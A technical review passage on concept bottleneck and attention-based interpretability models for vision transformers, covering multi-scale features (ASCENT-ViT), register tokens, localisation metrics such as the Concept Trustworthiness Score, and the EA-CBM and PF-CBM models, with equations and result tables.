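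A slot trained without annotations also has no name until a person looks at its maps and gives it one. Hong, Park and Pavlic describe one slot as focusing on the beak and upper torso, and another as responding to the beak, eyes and tail. Neither matches an entry in a field guide, and a birder could not easily say whether the score for such a slot is too high.

A method can start from named concepts without needing annotated images. *ConceptAttention* (2025) does this with diffusion transformers, which generate pictures from text and have learned from this to relate words to image regions. The method feeds in extra words as concepts, which take in information from the image patches and from one another but don't affect the picture. It then compares the resulting concept vectors with the patch vectors to produce a map for each word. These maps show where each word fits the image, but no classifier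 uses them to compute its decision.

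## What features at several scales add

The Concept Transformer compares concepts with patch tokens, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but few concepts are that size. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a bird's eye may be six pixels across while its wing covers thirty patches, and a small cyst on a CT scan may fill less than half a patch.

This design handles small concepts poorly. A patch that contains an eye also contains the feathers around it, so the patch's attention is split between "black eye" and "brown crown". A single patch can also add at most 1/196 to a concept's relevance score. The map is also coarse. A cyst of 10 by 10 pixels covers only 100 of the 256 pixels in a patch, so even a map that selects the right patch marks more healthy tissue than cyst.

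The same concept also appears at different sizes in different images. A beak may spread over nine patches in a close-up and fall inside one patch when the bird is far away. Nothing in a plain vision transformer relates the two cases, so it has to learn both from examples. A convolution responds in the same way when a pattern moves, but not when it grows, so Sinha and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe scale invariance as a known strength of convolutional networks. These networks do produce feature maps at decreasing resolution, though, and a pattern too large for the filters at one resolution may fit them at the next.

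### Scale in the image and depth in the network

In a convolutional network, feature maps shrink with depth, so deeper features are spatially coarser. A plain vision transformer keeps the same 14 by 14 grid of patches in every layer. Features from an earlier layer may be simpler, but their patches are the same size, so the value of using them depends on which concepts they contain.

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in every layer of four vision transformers. All four had the same 12-layer architecture, but one was trained on labelled images, CLIP on captioned images, and DINOv2 and MAE on images alone. The researchers passed 113,305 images through each network and recorded which ones activated each neuron most strongly. A tool called CLIP-Dissect then picked the best description of those images from a list of 20,000 common English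 words. The researchers kept only neurons whose description fitted better than the layer's average, about 310 to 330 of the 768 in each layer.

Colours dominated the first layer. In the supervised model, 19 first-layer neurons had the label "green". Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones, where colours had almost disappeared. The number of different concepts roughly doubled between the early layers, which had fewer than 100, and the late ones. ResNet50, a convolutional network, showed much the same order, which is less surprising because its early layers can only combine nearby pixels, whereas a vision transformer could in principle detect whole objects from the start.

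The last layer may still hold the colour information needed for a concept such as "red wing", which combines a colour with a part. The study counted only neurons that respond to one nameable thing, so it would miss colour information spread over many neurons, and more than half the neurons in each layer fell below the threshold. After fine-tuning on CUB-200-2011 or on microscope images of blood cells, the networks had fewer different concepts in their late layers, but a larger share of their labelled neurons responded to colours. A network adapted to birds may therefore keep more colour information than a general-purpose one.

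Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, compared layers without using words. They defined a concept as a cluster of nearby token vectors, whatever the cluster's shape, and searched for such clusters in four vision transformers using a quarter of ImageNet's training images. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, the patch tokens changed most between layers 6 and 7. From there on, the clusters followed object classes more closely and depended less on a patch's position in the image. In the supervised model, the change came later and more suddenly, between layers 9 and 10.

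At layer 6, all four models had clusters for structures, shapes and parts of objects. By layer 11, related clusters lay near each other in three of the models. For example, kinds of dog formed a group, and in DINO and MAE, human necks, shoulders and legs did too. The supervised model showed much less of this grouping. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that training on class labels may push similar things apart to avoid confusing them. However, their method is also least reliable for the supervised model, because they had to compress the vectors before clustering, and from layer 8 onwards the compression distorted distances much more in that model than in the others.

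Together, the two studies suggest that the best layer for reading a concept depends on the concept and on how the network was trained, so a designer who always reads the last layer may not be using the best one.

### Concept models that read several layers

In *MVP-CBM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced this guess with learned weights. They had examined an existing bottleneck model for skin disease and found that the concept "strawberry pattern, glomerular vessels" scored higher at layer 7 than at layers 9 or 11. They also predicted the concepts from individual layers and concluded that the last layer was not always best.

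MVP-CBM uses BiomedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP. It groups concepts under attributes such as colour, border and shape. In each layer $\ell$, it compares the CLS token with a text vector for each attribute, and a softmax over the attributes gives the layer's preference $p_\ell$ for the one in question. It then averages the layer's patch tokens into a vector $v_\ell$ and compares this with the text vector $t$ of a single concept:

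$$s_\ell=p_\ell\,\cos(v_\ell,t),\qquad w_\ell=\frac{e^{s_\ell}}{\sum_{\ell'}e^{s_{\ell'}}}.$$

A learned threshold removes layers with small weights $w_\ell$ and rescales the others. The concept score is the weighted sum of the remaining $s_\ell$, and a linear layer predicts the disease from the concept scores.

Most of the selection comes from the threshold, not the softmax. If a concept scores 0.3 in one layer and 0.1 in the other eleven, the softmax gives the first layer a weight of 0.100 and each of the others 0.082, so the weights are nearly equal.

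Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier concept bottleneck models on several medical datasets. Their comparison of raw scores at layers 7, 9 and 11 is weak evidence that layer 7 holds the concept. CLIP-style training matches text only with the network's final output, and similarities at different depths may not be on the same scale. Their test of how accurately each layer predicts the concepts is more convincing. Neither result is evidence about small concepts. Every layer has the same patch grid, and averaging the patches discards location, so a doctor who doubts the score for a blood vessel pattern has no map showing where the model found it.

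### ASCENT-ViT: a feature pyramid beside the transformer

ASCENT-ViT, which Sinha and colleagues presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, extracts finer detail directly from the image with a small convolutional network that runs beside the vision transformer. It adds the network's output to the patch tokens and passes them to a concept module much like the Concept Transformer. On ViT-Base, all the additions make up about 2.4% of the model's parameters, compared with 2% for the concept module alone.

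The convolutional network has three blocks, and each outputs a map of feature vectors. The maps have 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's height and width, which for an image of 224 by 224 pixels means grids of 28, 14 and 7 positions a side. Researchers call such a set of maps a feature pyramid. The total number of positions is

$$28^2+14^2+7^2=784+196+49=1{,}029.$$

The paper gives the same total but lists 1,024, 196 and 16 positions for the three maps, which add up to 1,236. Each patch contains four positions on the finest map, while each position on the coarsest map covers four patches.

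Ordinary cross-attention would compare every patch token with all 1,029 positions. ASCENT-ViT instead uses deformable attention, an operation from object detection that reads only a few positions and learns where to find them. For a patch token $z_q$ at location $p_q$, the output is

$$\mathrm{MSDA}(z_q,p_q,c)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}W_m\left[\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{miqk}\,W'_m\,c_i\big(\phi_i(p_q)+\Delta p_{miqk}\big)\right].$$

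Here $c_i$ is the feature map at scale $i$, and $\phi_i$ converts the patch's location into coordinates on that map. The layer computes an offset $\Delta p_{miqk}$ from the patch token, adds it to these coordinates and takes the feature vector at the resulting point. It multiplies this vector by a learned matrix $W'_m$ and by a weight $A_{miqk}$, also computed from the patch token, then sums the results over all points and scales. The matrices $W_m$ combine the $M$ heads.

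Each of ASCENT-ViT's 16 heads reads four points at each of three scales, so it reads 12 points for each patch, about 1% of the 1,029 positions. For a patch on a bird's head, one point on the fine map could land on the eye, and another on the coarse map could cover the outline of the body.

The offsets in deformable attention can also point outside the patch, so a token can carry evidence from elsewhere in the image, as it already can through self-attention. The explanation map shows which patches attend to a concept, but not which points the layer sampled to compute their tokens.

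### Fusion, concepts and the loss

A single equation controls how much of the pyramid enters each patch token:

$$z=\mathrm{norm}\big(z_q+\psi\cdot I\cdot \mathrm{MSDA}(z_q,p_q,c)\big).$$

$I$ is a learned vector whose entries start at 0.01, so training begins with tokens close to those of the plain vision transformer. Sinha and colleagues fixed the number $\psi$ in advance for each dataset, using 2 for aPascal/aYahoo, 1 for the birds, and 0.5 for Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) and the kidney scans of KiTS. The function "norm" rescales each token to a standard range.

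On the bird images, Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell when $\psi$ was too large, which they attribute to convolutional features dominating the patch tokens. But only the product of $\psi$ and $I$ enters the equation, so a model with $\psi=1$ and a doubled $I$ can compute anything that a model with $\psi=2$ can. The choice of $\psi$ can therefore affect only how training proceeds, such as how strongly the pyramid contributes at the start and how quickly that contribution changes.

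The fusion step adds detail to each token but leaves the number of patch tokens at 196. The concept map therefore still has 14 by 14 cells, each more than twice the area of the 10-pixel cyst. A pyramid could help the model detect the cyst, but it can't make the map's outline of the cyst any finer.

The enriched tokens then attend to the concepts, with separate attention tables for spatial and global ones, and the model adds the logits from the two. For datasets that mark where concepts appear, the training loss is

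$$L=L_{\mathrm{cls}}+\lambda\,\lVert A_{\mathrm{spatial}}-H\rVert_F,$$

where $H$ again holds the annotated locations and $\lambda$ is 1. Unlike the explanation loss of Rigotti and colleagues, this formula does not square the norm, so the pull towards the annotations does not weaken as the attention approaches them.

Global concepts may gain nothing from the pyramid. The model removes the CLS token before the fusion step and puts it back afterwards. If it then compares global concepts with the CLS token, as the Concept Transformer does, the pyramid cannot affect their scores. The results on aPascal/aYahoo, where all concepts are global, are consistent with this. The concept error was 0.088 with the pyramid and 0.089 without it, and accuracy was 81.9% either way. Raising $\psi$ to 10 lowered the error to 0.083, but the paper reports no spread for the comparison.

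### Whether new images need annotations

It is unclear from the equations whether ASCENT-ViT needs concept annotations for each new image. The prediction is a function of the tokens $z$ and of $C$, which the paper describes as the human-annotated concepts associated with the image. Read literally, the equations would require a radiologist to annotate a scan as showing a cyst before the model could identify one.

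More likely, $C$ is a fixed list of all the concepts. The paper calls the concepts one-hot, meaning that each is a row of zeros with a single 1. Multiplying such a row by the learned matrix $P_k$ picks out one row of $P_k$, which serves as the concept's embedding and is the same for every image. The Concept Transformer works this way, and Sinha and colleagues describe their module as similar to it. If this reading is right, the annotations enter only through $H$, during training.

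ASCENT-ViT almost certainly needs annotations for training but not for use, and its results on AwA2 support this. AwA2 assigns attributes to whole classes, so an image's list of attributes largely identifies the animal. A model that received this list should have done far better than a plain vision transformer, but ASCENT-ViT reached only 63.7% with ViT-Large, while a plain ViT-Base reached 61.7%.

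### Accuracy and localisation

Sinha and colleagues compared ASCENT-ViT with their own rerun of the Concept Transformer on three vision transformers, ViT-Base, ViT-Large and Swin. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches in deeper layers, so it already works at several scales. For the birds and AwA2, they measured localisation by the pixel true positive rate, the percentage of annotated concept pixels that the model identifies. For the kidney scans, they used pixel accuracy, the percentage of all pixels, including background, that the model labels correctly.

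The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs. The more precise standard deviations for localisation come from the first version of *Leveraging Scale-aware Representations for improved Concept-Representation Alignment in ViTs* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2025).

| Measure (%) | Network | Concept Transformer | ASCENT-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, accuracy | ViT-Base | 84.41 ± 0.3 | 85.71 ± 0.3 |
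| Birds, accuracy | ViT-Large | 86.31 ± 0.2 | 87.26 ± 0.3 |
| Birds, accuracy | Swin | 85.71 ± 0.1 | 85.74 ± 0.1 |
| Birds, true positive rate | ViT-Base | 82.25 ± 0.32 | 83.93 ± 0.21 |
| Birds, true positive rate | ViT-Large | 83.55 ± 1.14 | 87.21 ± 0.97 |
| Birds, true positive rate | Swin | 82.28 ± 0.83 | 83.41 ± 1.33 |
| AwA2, accuracy | ViT-Base | 62.3 ± 0.2 | 62.3 ± 0.1 |
| AwA2, accuracy | ViT-Large | 63.6 ± 0.1 | 63.7 ± 0.1 |
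| AwA2, accuracy | Swin | 62.3 ± 0.1 | 62.5 ± 0.4 |
| AwA2, true positive rate | ViT-Base | 64.02 ± 0.56 | 64.11 ± 1.21 |
| AwA2, true positive rate | ViT-Large | 68.04 ± 1.44 | 73.12 ± 0.39 |
| AwA2, true positive rate | Swin | 67.84 ± 0.75 | 69.66 ± 0.44 |
| KiTS, pixel accuracy | ViT-Base | 91.89 ± 2.45 | 92.33 ± 0.87 |
| KiTS, pixel accuracy | ViT-Large | 94.33 ± 2.03 | 95.84 ± 1.89 |
| KiTS, pixel accuracy | Swin | 92.81 ± 1.87 | 93.02 ± 1.35 |

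The clearest improvement was in localisation on ViT-Large, where the true positive rate rose by 3.7 points on the birds and 5.1 on AwA2. Both gains were well outside the spread between runs. On ViT-Base, the rate rose by 1.7 points on the birds and hardly at all on AwA2. Accuracy in naming the bird rose by about one point on the two plain vision transformers and stayed the same on Swin. On AwA2, accuracy barely changed on any network.

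On the kidney scans, the gain was about 1.5 points on ViT-Large, 0.4 on ViT-Base and 0.2 on Swin, although the paper reports about 1.5 points across all architectures. Even the gain on ViT-Large is smaller than the standard deviation of either model being compared. These figures therefore don't show that the pyramid helps to find small cysts, which are one of the best reasons to want finer features.

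An ordinary concept bottleneck on ViT-Large scored lower than both attention-based models on the birds (81.0%) and AwA2 (53.1%). On aPascal/aYahoo it reached 81.1%, against 81.9% for ASCENT-ViT, a difference no larger than the spread.

The AwA2 accuracies are oddly low for every model. The same networks did more than 20 points better on the bird dataset, even though it has only about 59 photographs per class, compared with about 750 in AwA2, and many of its species look alike. The paper doesn't explain why, so the AwA2 figures are safer for comparing the modules than for judging how well either one works.

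### Whether scale explains the gains

If ASCENT-ViT helps because plain vision transformers lack features at several scales, it should help less on networks that already have them. Sinha and colleagues cite the small gains on Swin, which has such features, as support. The results for ViT-Base and ViT-Large fit less well. Both cut the image into the same 196 patches and lack built-in features at several scales, yet the true positive rate on AwA2 rose by 0.1 points on one and 5.1 on the other.

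The accuracy gains on the birds are also mixed. Two convolutional networks gained 0.5 and 0.6 points from the extra modules. DeiT, a plain vision transformer with a training recipe designed for smaller datasets, gained less than 0.2 points, well within its spread of up to 0.8. A ViT-Base trained with DINO gained 0.7 points.

To see what each module contributes, Sinha and colleagues added them one at a time to ViT-Base:

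| Model | Handwritten digits | Birds | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base alone | 93.82% | 82.91% | 61.7% |
| With the concept module | 95.71% | 84.41% | 62.1% |
| With the concept module and the pyramid | 95.65% | 85.17% | 62.7% |
| With deformable attention as well | 95.84% | 85.73% | 63.4% |

On the birds, the concept module contributed just over half of the total gain of 2.8 points, while the pyramid added 0.8 points and deformable attention added 0.6. On AwA2, the full model scored 63.4% in the same test, 1.3 points above the concept module alone. All these figures come from single runs, and the AwA2 difference disappeared in the main comparison, where both averaged 62.3% over three runs.

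The test also measures only class accuracy, although the larger gains were in localisation. It doesn't include a pyramid with only one level, which would still process the pixels a second time through a convolutional network, but without the extra scales. Comparing that model with the full pyramid would show whether the extra scales matter. A more direct test would sort the concepts by size and check whether small ones, such as eyes and cysts, gained the most. The paper instead shows individual images in which ASCENT-ViT's maps cover the tip of a beak, the edges of a wing and the middle of a cyst more fully than the Concept Transformer's.

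### What the localisation measures miss

The true positive rate doesn't count false positives. A map that marked the entire photograph as "curved beak" would score 100%, because it would include every pixel of the beak. The rate also depends on the attention threshold above which a pixel counts as identified. A lower threshold raises the rate for any model, and the paper doesn't state which threshold it used. A gain of five points could therefore mean that the attention fits the concept better, or that it covers a larger area.

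Intersection over union would distinguish the two. It divides the area the map and the annotation share by the total area they cover together, so marking too much lowers the score. For the 10-pixel cyst inside a single patch, the best possible score on a 14 by 14 grid would be 100/256, or 0.39. The paper mentions another suitable measure for the birds, the full difference between the attention table and the annotations, but reports no values for it.

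Pixel accuracy does penalise false positives, but background pixels dominate the score. In one kidney scan with a small cyst, ASCENT-ViT scored 91.2% and the Concept Transformer 88.4%. If these scores cover the whole image, a map that marked no cyst at all would have scored higher than both if the cyst filled less than 8.8% of the image (about 17 patches), and a small cyst probably fills much less.

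On AwA2, where Segment Anything drew the masks, the true positive rate measures agreement with another model's outlines.

ASCENT-ViT's class accuracy on the birds, 87.3%, is higher than that of the rerun Concept Transformer, but lower than the 88.0% that Rigotti and colleagues originally reported and the 87.7% that Hong, Kim and colleagues obtained with a plain ViT-Large trained without concepts. Comparing models trained in one laboratory under the same conditions is fairer than comparing results across papers, but ASCENT-ViT's one-point gain over the rerun is smaller than the difference between laboratories running the same model. The main evidence for the pyramid is therefore its effect on localisation.

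### Linking small concepts to large ones

ASCENT-ViT processes spatial and global concepts in parallel and sums their contributions. It can detect both a wheel and a car in a photograph, but it can't show that the wheel is part of the evidence for the car. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, try to recover such links without using concept annotations in training.

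Their method starts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector as the sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry will correspond to one concept. They train one on patch tokens, with 8,192 entries, and another on the vector that summarises the whole image, with 2,048. A table called the bridge then predicts the global concepts from the local ones:

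$$z_{G,\mathrm{app}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(B\bar z_L+b).$$

Here $\bar z_L$ gives the strength of each local concept, pooled over the image, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The entry $B_{ij}$ measures how much local concept $j$ contributes to global concept $i$. Training keeps these entries nonnegative and most of them at or near zero, so each global concept has a short list of parts. Training starts with the two autoencoders separately, because a bridge between two sets of changing concepts would be unstable. It then fits the bridge with both autoencoders fixed, and finally alternates between updating the local autoencoder and the bridge.

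Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the bridge on Part-ImageNet, which divides its images into 11 broad categories and marks the parts of each object, such as a bird's head or wing. They found the dictionary entry that best matched each category and each part, then checked whether the bridge linked the right pairs. With one type of autoencoder, 90% of the bridge's links were correct, and they covered 89% of the true links. Counting which concepts occur together gave 83% and 63%. With another type, the bridge's links covered 65% of the true ones, compared with 58% for counting. The counting scores are consistent with a total of 40 true links, so the bridge's advantage would be about ten links with the first autoencoder and three with the second.

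The bridge also explains a classifier's predictions, but less directly than its diagrams suggest. The classifier computes the class from the global concepts $z_G$, which come from the summary vector. The local concepts explain $z_{G,\mathrm{app}}$, the bridge's approximation of $z_G$. If "wheel" contributes strongly to "car", the image contains a wheel and the bridge has learned to associate wheels with the "car" concept. However, the "car" score in $z_G$ may still have come from something else in the image, such as the road.

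## Tying each concept to its place in the image

Attention-based concept models link a concept to a place in the image through the patch token for that place. If the token over a bird's wing attends to "red wing", the concept's attention map marks the wing. The map shows the correct location of the evidence only if that token mostly contains information about the wing, which may not be true in a vision transformer.

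### What a patch token records

Without position embeddings, self-attention treats an image as an unordered set of patches, so shuffling them would not change the predicted class. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) found that a vision transformer without position embeddings was only about 1.6 points less accurate on ImageNet, while swapping 25,000 pairs of pixels before dividing the image into patches lowered accuracy by 25.2 points. The contents of the patches are usually enough to identify the object, and training on class labels does little to make the network keep track of where each patch was.

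Position embeddings keep the tokens distinct. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) tested whether a single linear layer could reconstruct the token at one place from the token at another. Without position embeddings, reconstruction worked about equally well at any distance, so tokens from different places had become nearly interchangeable. With them, reconstruction got worse as the distance grew in almost all the models. But a token can encode its own position and still contain a lot of information about the rest of the image.

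Some tokens lose much of their local content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. In the largest model, about 2.4% of patch tokens had vectors far longer than the rest. These outliers mostly lay over uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. A linear classifier could identify the exact position of an ordinary token 41.7% of the time, but that of an outlier only 22.8% of the time. The researchers also tried to identify the bird species in CUB photographs from one randomly chosen token per image. Accuracy was 18.6% with ordinary tokens, 84.9% with outliers and 91.3% with the CLS token, so a token over empty background could hold most of the information needed to identify the bird.

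Darcet and colleagues conclude that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. They found outlier tokens in the three largest DINOv2 models and in networks trained on class labels or captions, but not in the original DINO. This worsens the Concept Transformer's problem with background patches, because the token for a patch of water may itself encode the species.

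To remedy this, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, which the network can use as storage and discards at the end. The outliers disappeared and the attention maps looked much cleaner, but a cleaner map isn't necessarily more informative. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, point out that if the CLS token attends mainly to the registers, its attention to the patches may explain little about the summary it forms. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, measured how well the CLS token's attention outlined the object in an image. With registers, the overlap with the true outline rose from 0.47 to 0.61 in the largest DINOv2 model, but fell from 0.55 to 0.52 in ViT-Large.

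Ma and colleagues also traced how the outliers form. In ViT-Large, the affected patches first attended unusually strongly to the CLS token, with a weight of up to 0.40 at layer 15. Their vectors lengthened sharply from about layer 17, and the CLS token began to attend to them around layers 18 to 20. Blocking all attention from patches to the CLS token cut the outliers' average length by 76%, from 523 to 124. Ordinary background tokens have a length of about 50, so this attention accounts for most, but not all, of the excess length.

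Blocking it in OpenCLIP, a network trained like CLIP, also helped match patches to object names. On one standard benchmark, the overlap with the true regions rose from 33.4% to 40.5% without retraining. But patches can still exchange information, so even a repaired token doesn't represent only its own patch.

### Saliency maps and the Concept Trustworthiness Score

Ordinary concept bottleneck models have a localisation problem too. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which are heat maps of influential pixels, for individual concept scores. In images where the models had predicted the concepts correctly, the influential pixels for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and three saliency methods all missed the leg for "leg colour".

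The independently trained model had the same problem, even though the part that predicts concepts never learns directly from the class labels. The class-level concept labels could explain this, since any feature that identifies a species also predicts that species' label for wing pattern. Still, the evidence is a few example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

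Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this kind of inspection into a measurement. In one of their examples, a model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and after they removed the bird's head from the picture, the probability was still 82.7%. Their Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS) starts from a map of the evidence for a concept. For models without a map of their own, they used Grad-CAM++, which estimates from the network's gradients how much each position in a late layer contributes. They enlarged the map to the size of the image, found its highest point and centred a window of 90 by 90 pixels on it. The concept scores a hit if the annotated body part lies inside the window:

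$$S=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x\in I_c}\mathbf{1}\{\text{part}_c(x)\subseteq\text{window}_c(x)\}.$$

$I_c$ is the set of images that show concept $c$, and $C$ is the number of concepts.

The window covers about 16% of a 224-by-224 image (8,100 of 50,176 pixels), which makes the test lenient. Even though Huang and colleagues cropped each photograph to the bird, one window can hold the forehead, crown, eye and beak, so a "grey forehead" map that peaks on the beak would pass.

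A window placed at random would contain a given point at most 16% of the time. Ordinary CBMs scored between 18.9% and 26.2% on five convolutional networks, but only 11.7% to 13.7% on three transformers, which is no better than random placement. The gap may be partly due to Grad-CAM++, which assigns evidence to a token's position, although in a transformer that evidence may have come from elsewhere in the image.

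Huang and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the usual averaging over all positions, which mixes features from different regions before the model predicts any concept. Their model, ProtoCBM, compares every position with 2,000 learned prototypes of object parts and keeps only the best match for each. Additional loss terms keep deep feature maps aligned with shallow ones and with rotated or flipped copies of the image. Without location annotations, ProtoCBM reached 62.8% to 70.5% on the convolutional networks and 42.4% to 47.2% on the transformers, while remaining as accurate as ordinary CBMs.

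### EA-CBM: training on the regions themselves

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, kept the averaging and instead trained the map on annotated regions. Their evidence-aligned concept bottleneck model (EA-CBM) uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 network, whose last layer has a 16 by 16 grid of patch tokens. Each concept has a learned vector $w_c$, called a filter, and a number $b_c$. The evidence for concept $c$ at patch $p$, and the resulting concept score, are

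$$e_c(p)=w_c\cdot F(p)+b_c,\qquad z_c=\frac{1}{256}\sum_{p}e_c(p),$$

where $F(p)$ is the patch token. A linear classifier predicts the class from the scores. Because no softmax runs over the concepts, a wing can score highly for both "black" and "striped".

Three additional losses use the annotated regions, which the model needs only during training. The first, region-filter matching, averages the tokens inside a region into one vector $r$ and asks which concept filter it resembles most:

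$$L_{\mathrm{match}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(r,w_c)/0.12)}{\sum_{d}\exp(\cos(r,w_d)/0.12)}.$$

If the vector for a red wing has a cosine of 0.5 with the "red wing" filter and 0.4 with the "red crown" filter, and these are the only two concepts, the softmax gives "red wing" a share of 0.70. Training increases this share, which separates concepts that often occur in the same birds. The softmax also makes "black wing" and "striped wing" compete when both describe the same region, but this affects only the training loss, not the final scores.

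Matching does not stop a filter from responding elsewhere as well. Spatial grounding therefore pushes the evidence above zero inside the region and below zero outside it:

$$L_{\mathrm{grnd}}=\tfrac12\Big[\big\langle\mathrm{softplus}(-\tilde e_c/0.2)\big\rangle_{\mathrm{in}}+\big\langle\mathrm{softplus}(\tilde e_c/0.2)\big\rangle_{\mathrm{out}}\Big].$$

Here $\tilde e_c$ is the evidence without $b_c$, the angle brackets denote averages over patches, and softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero for negative inputs and rises steadily for positive ones. The inside and outside averages have equal weight, so a small part such as an eye counts as much as a large one such as a wing.

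For the third loss, Yan and colleagues altered the image. They replaced the concept's region with a mixture of blurred image, average colour and noise, and did the same to up to four control regions of similar size on the same object. If $\Delta_{\mathrm{tar}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ are the resulting changes in the concept score, the loss for one control is

$$L_{\mathrm{pert}}=\mathrm{softplus}\big(0.25-(\Delta_{\mathrm{ctrl}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{tar}})\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{softplus}(0.25+\Delta_{\mathrm{tar}})+\tfrac12\,h(\Delta_{\mathrm{ctrl}}),$$

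where $h$ grows with the size of the change in either direction. The loss is small when removing the right region lowers the score and removing another region leaves it alone. The controls matter because any blotch on a bird may disturb the network, whichever part it covers.

On CUB, EA-CBM had a CTS of 98.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best of twelve other concept models on the same network. It named the species correctly 86.0% of the time, slightly more often than any of them. Across six datasets with annotated regions, its lead in CTS ranged from 8.6 to 42.2 points. For concepts covering less than 1% of the image, it scored 83.8% on average over five of the datasets, while three of the other models scored 38.8% to 52.1%.

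When Yan and colleagues removed the three region losses, CTS fell by between 35.1 and 80.6 points, depending on the dataset. Class accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on five datasets and by 1.6 on the sixth, a small collection of building facades. On CUB, CTS dropped to 17.8%, lower than for any of the twelve other models. An architecture that computes its scores from a map therefore doesn't localise concepts well unless it is trained to.

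These scores are not directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' scores. Yan and colleagues counted a hit if the window touched the annotated region, except on CUB, where it had to contain the marked point. They also don't mention cropping the images to the bird. A bird half as wide and half as high as the picture would have a 112-by-112-pixel bounding box, and the window could cover 65% of it. ProtoCBM scored only 27.6% on CUB in Yan and colleagues' comparison.

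A high CTS also doesn't mean that the model predicts concepts correctly, because CTS is calculated over all images that show a concept, whether or not the model detected it. EA-CBM's mean average precision for the CUB concepts, which measures how well its scores rank images with a concept above those without it, was only 32.1%. The other models did no better, and CUB's image-level labels are noisy. Still, a map that highlights the wing is of limited use if the model often gets the wing's colour wrong.

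Yan and colleagues then kept concept labels and regions for only a fraction of the training images and used just the class label for the rest. The results on CUB, from one run each, were:

| Images with concept annotations | CTS | CTS without region losses | Concept precision | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (200 images) | 85.5% | 13.4% | 23.0% | 84.9% |
| 10% | 92.3% | 14.0% | 25.2% | 85.7% |
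| 25% | 96.9% | 16.6% | 29.1% | 85.5% |
| 100% | 98.4% | 17.8% | 32.0% | 85.9% |

With 5% of the annotations, EA-CBM still localised concepts better than every competitor trained on all the annotations, across all six datasets. Predicting the concepts correctly took more labels. On the building facades, precision fell from 81.5% to 47.2%. When the researchers kept all the concept labels and cut only the region annotations to 5%, precision on the facades fell only to 77.2%, and CTS was 78.1%. Cutting region annotations therefore seems to do less harm than cutting concept labels.

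### PF-CBM: one attention map for each body part

EA-CBM learns a separate map for every concept, although many bird concepts share a location. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) introduces PF-CBM, in which concepts on the same body part share an attention map. The model has 12 of these maps, one for each part, and a fixed table assigns 293 of CUB's 312 attributes to the parts. All 39 wing attributes, for example, use the wing map. The 19 attributes not assigned to a part describe size and shape, and they use a separate map of the whole bird.

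The patch tokens come from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, which stays unchanged during training. At 512 by 512 pixels, each image gives a 32 by 32 grid. A small network called the foreground gate estimates the probability $g_n$ that patch $n$ belongs to the bird. Each part $m$ has a learned query $q_m$, and its attention to patch $n$ is a softmax over the patches of

$$S_{mn}=\frac{q_m\cdot k_n}{\sqrt d}+\log(g_n+\varepsilon)-\frac{\lVert\phi_n-\mu_m\rVert^2}{2\sigma_m^2}.$$

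The first term compares the query with the patch's key $k_n$. The second suppresses the background, with a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The third is a Gaussian position prior, which favours patches whose grid position $\phi_n$ is near the part's expected position $\mu_m$. Training can change both $\mu_m$, which starts at the part's average position in annotated images, and the standard deviation $\sigma_m$, which starts at 5 patches. Initially, the prior multiplies the weight of a patch 5 steps from the expected position by 0.61, and that of a patch 15 steps away by 0.011, so it influences where the query attends without determining it.

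The model uses the attention weights to average the patch tokens into one token per part. It predicts each attribute from only that attribute's part token, and a linear classifier predicts the species from the attribute probabilities. Unlike in the Concept Transformer, the softmax runs over patches, so attributes do not compete and a patch of sky can receive almost no weight.

Ramachandram argues that the prior is necessary because, without it, exchanging any two queries would leave the concept loss unchanged. That invariance doesn't strictly hold once the table is fixed, since the beak query must predict beak attributes. But species and attributes are so closely correlated in CUB that a query can predict its attributes from almost any part of the bird, and the concept loss therefore does little to make the beak query locate the beak.

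For images with keypoints, an alignment loss pulls the centre of each attention map towards the keypoint. Ramachandram checked how often the patch with the most attention was within one patch of the keypoint. This allows 9 of the 1,024 patches, or 0.9% of the image, so the test is much stricter than CTS, which uses a 16% window.

| Images with keypoints in the alignment loss | Most-attended patch near keypoint | Class accuracy |
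|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 269 | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,348 | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 (all) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Twenty-seven images, fewer than one for every seven species, produced three quarters of the full result. Accuracy hardly changed as the number of images rose above 27. The paper reports that accuracy stays within one point of the supervised model even without keypoints, but the table shows a difference of 2.5 points.

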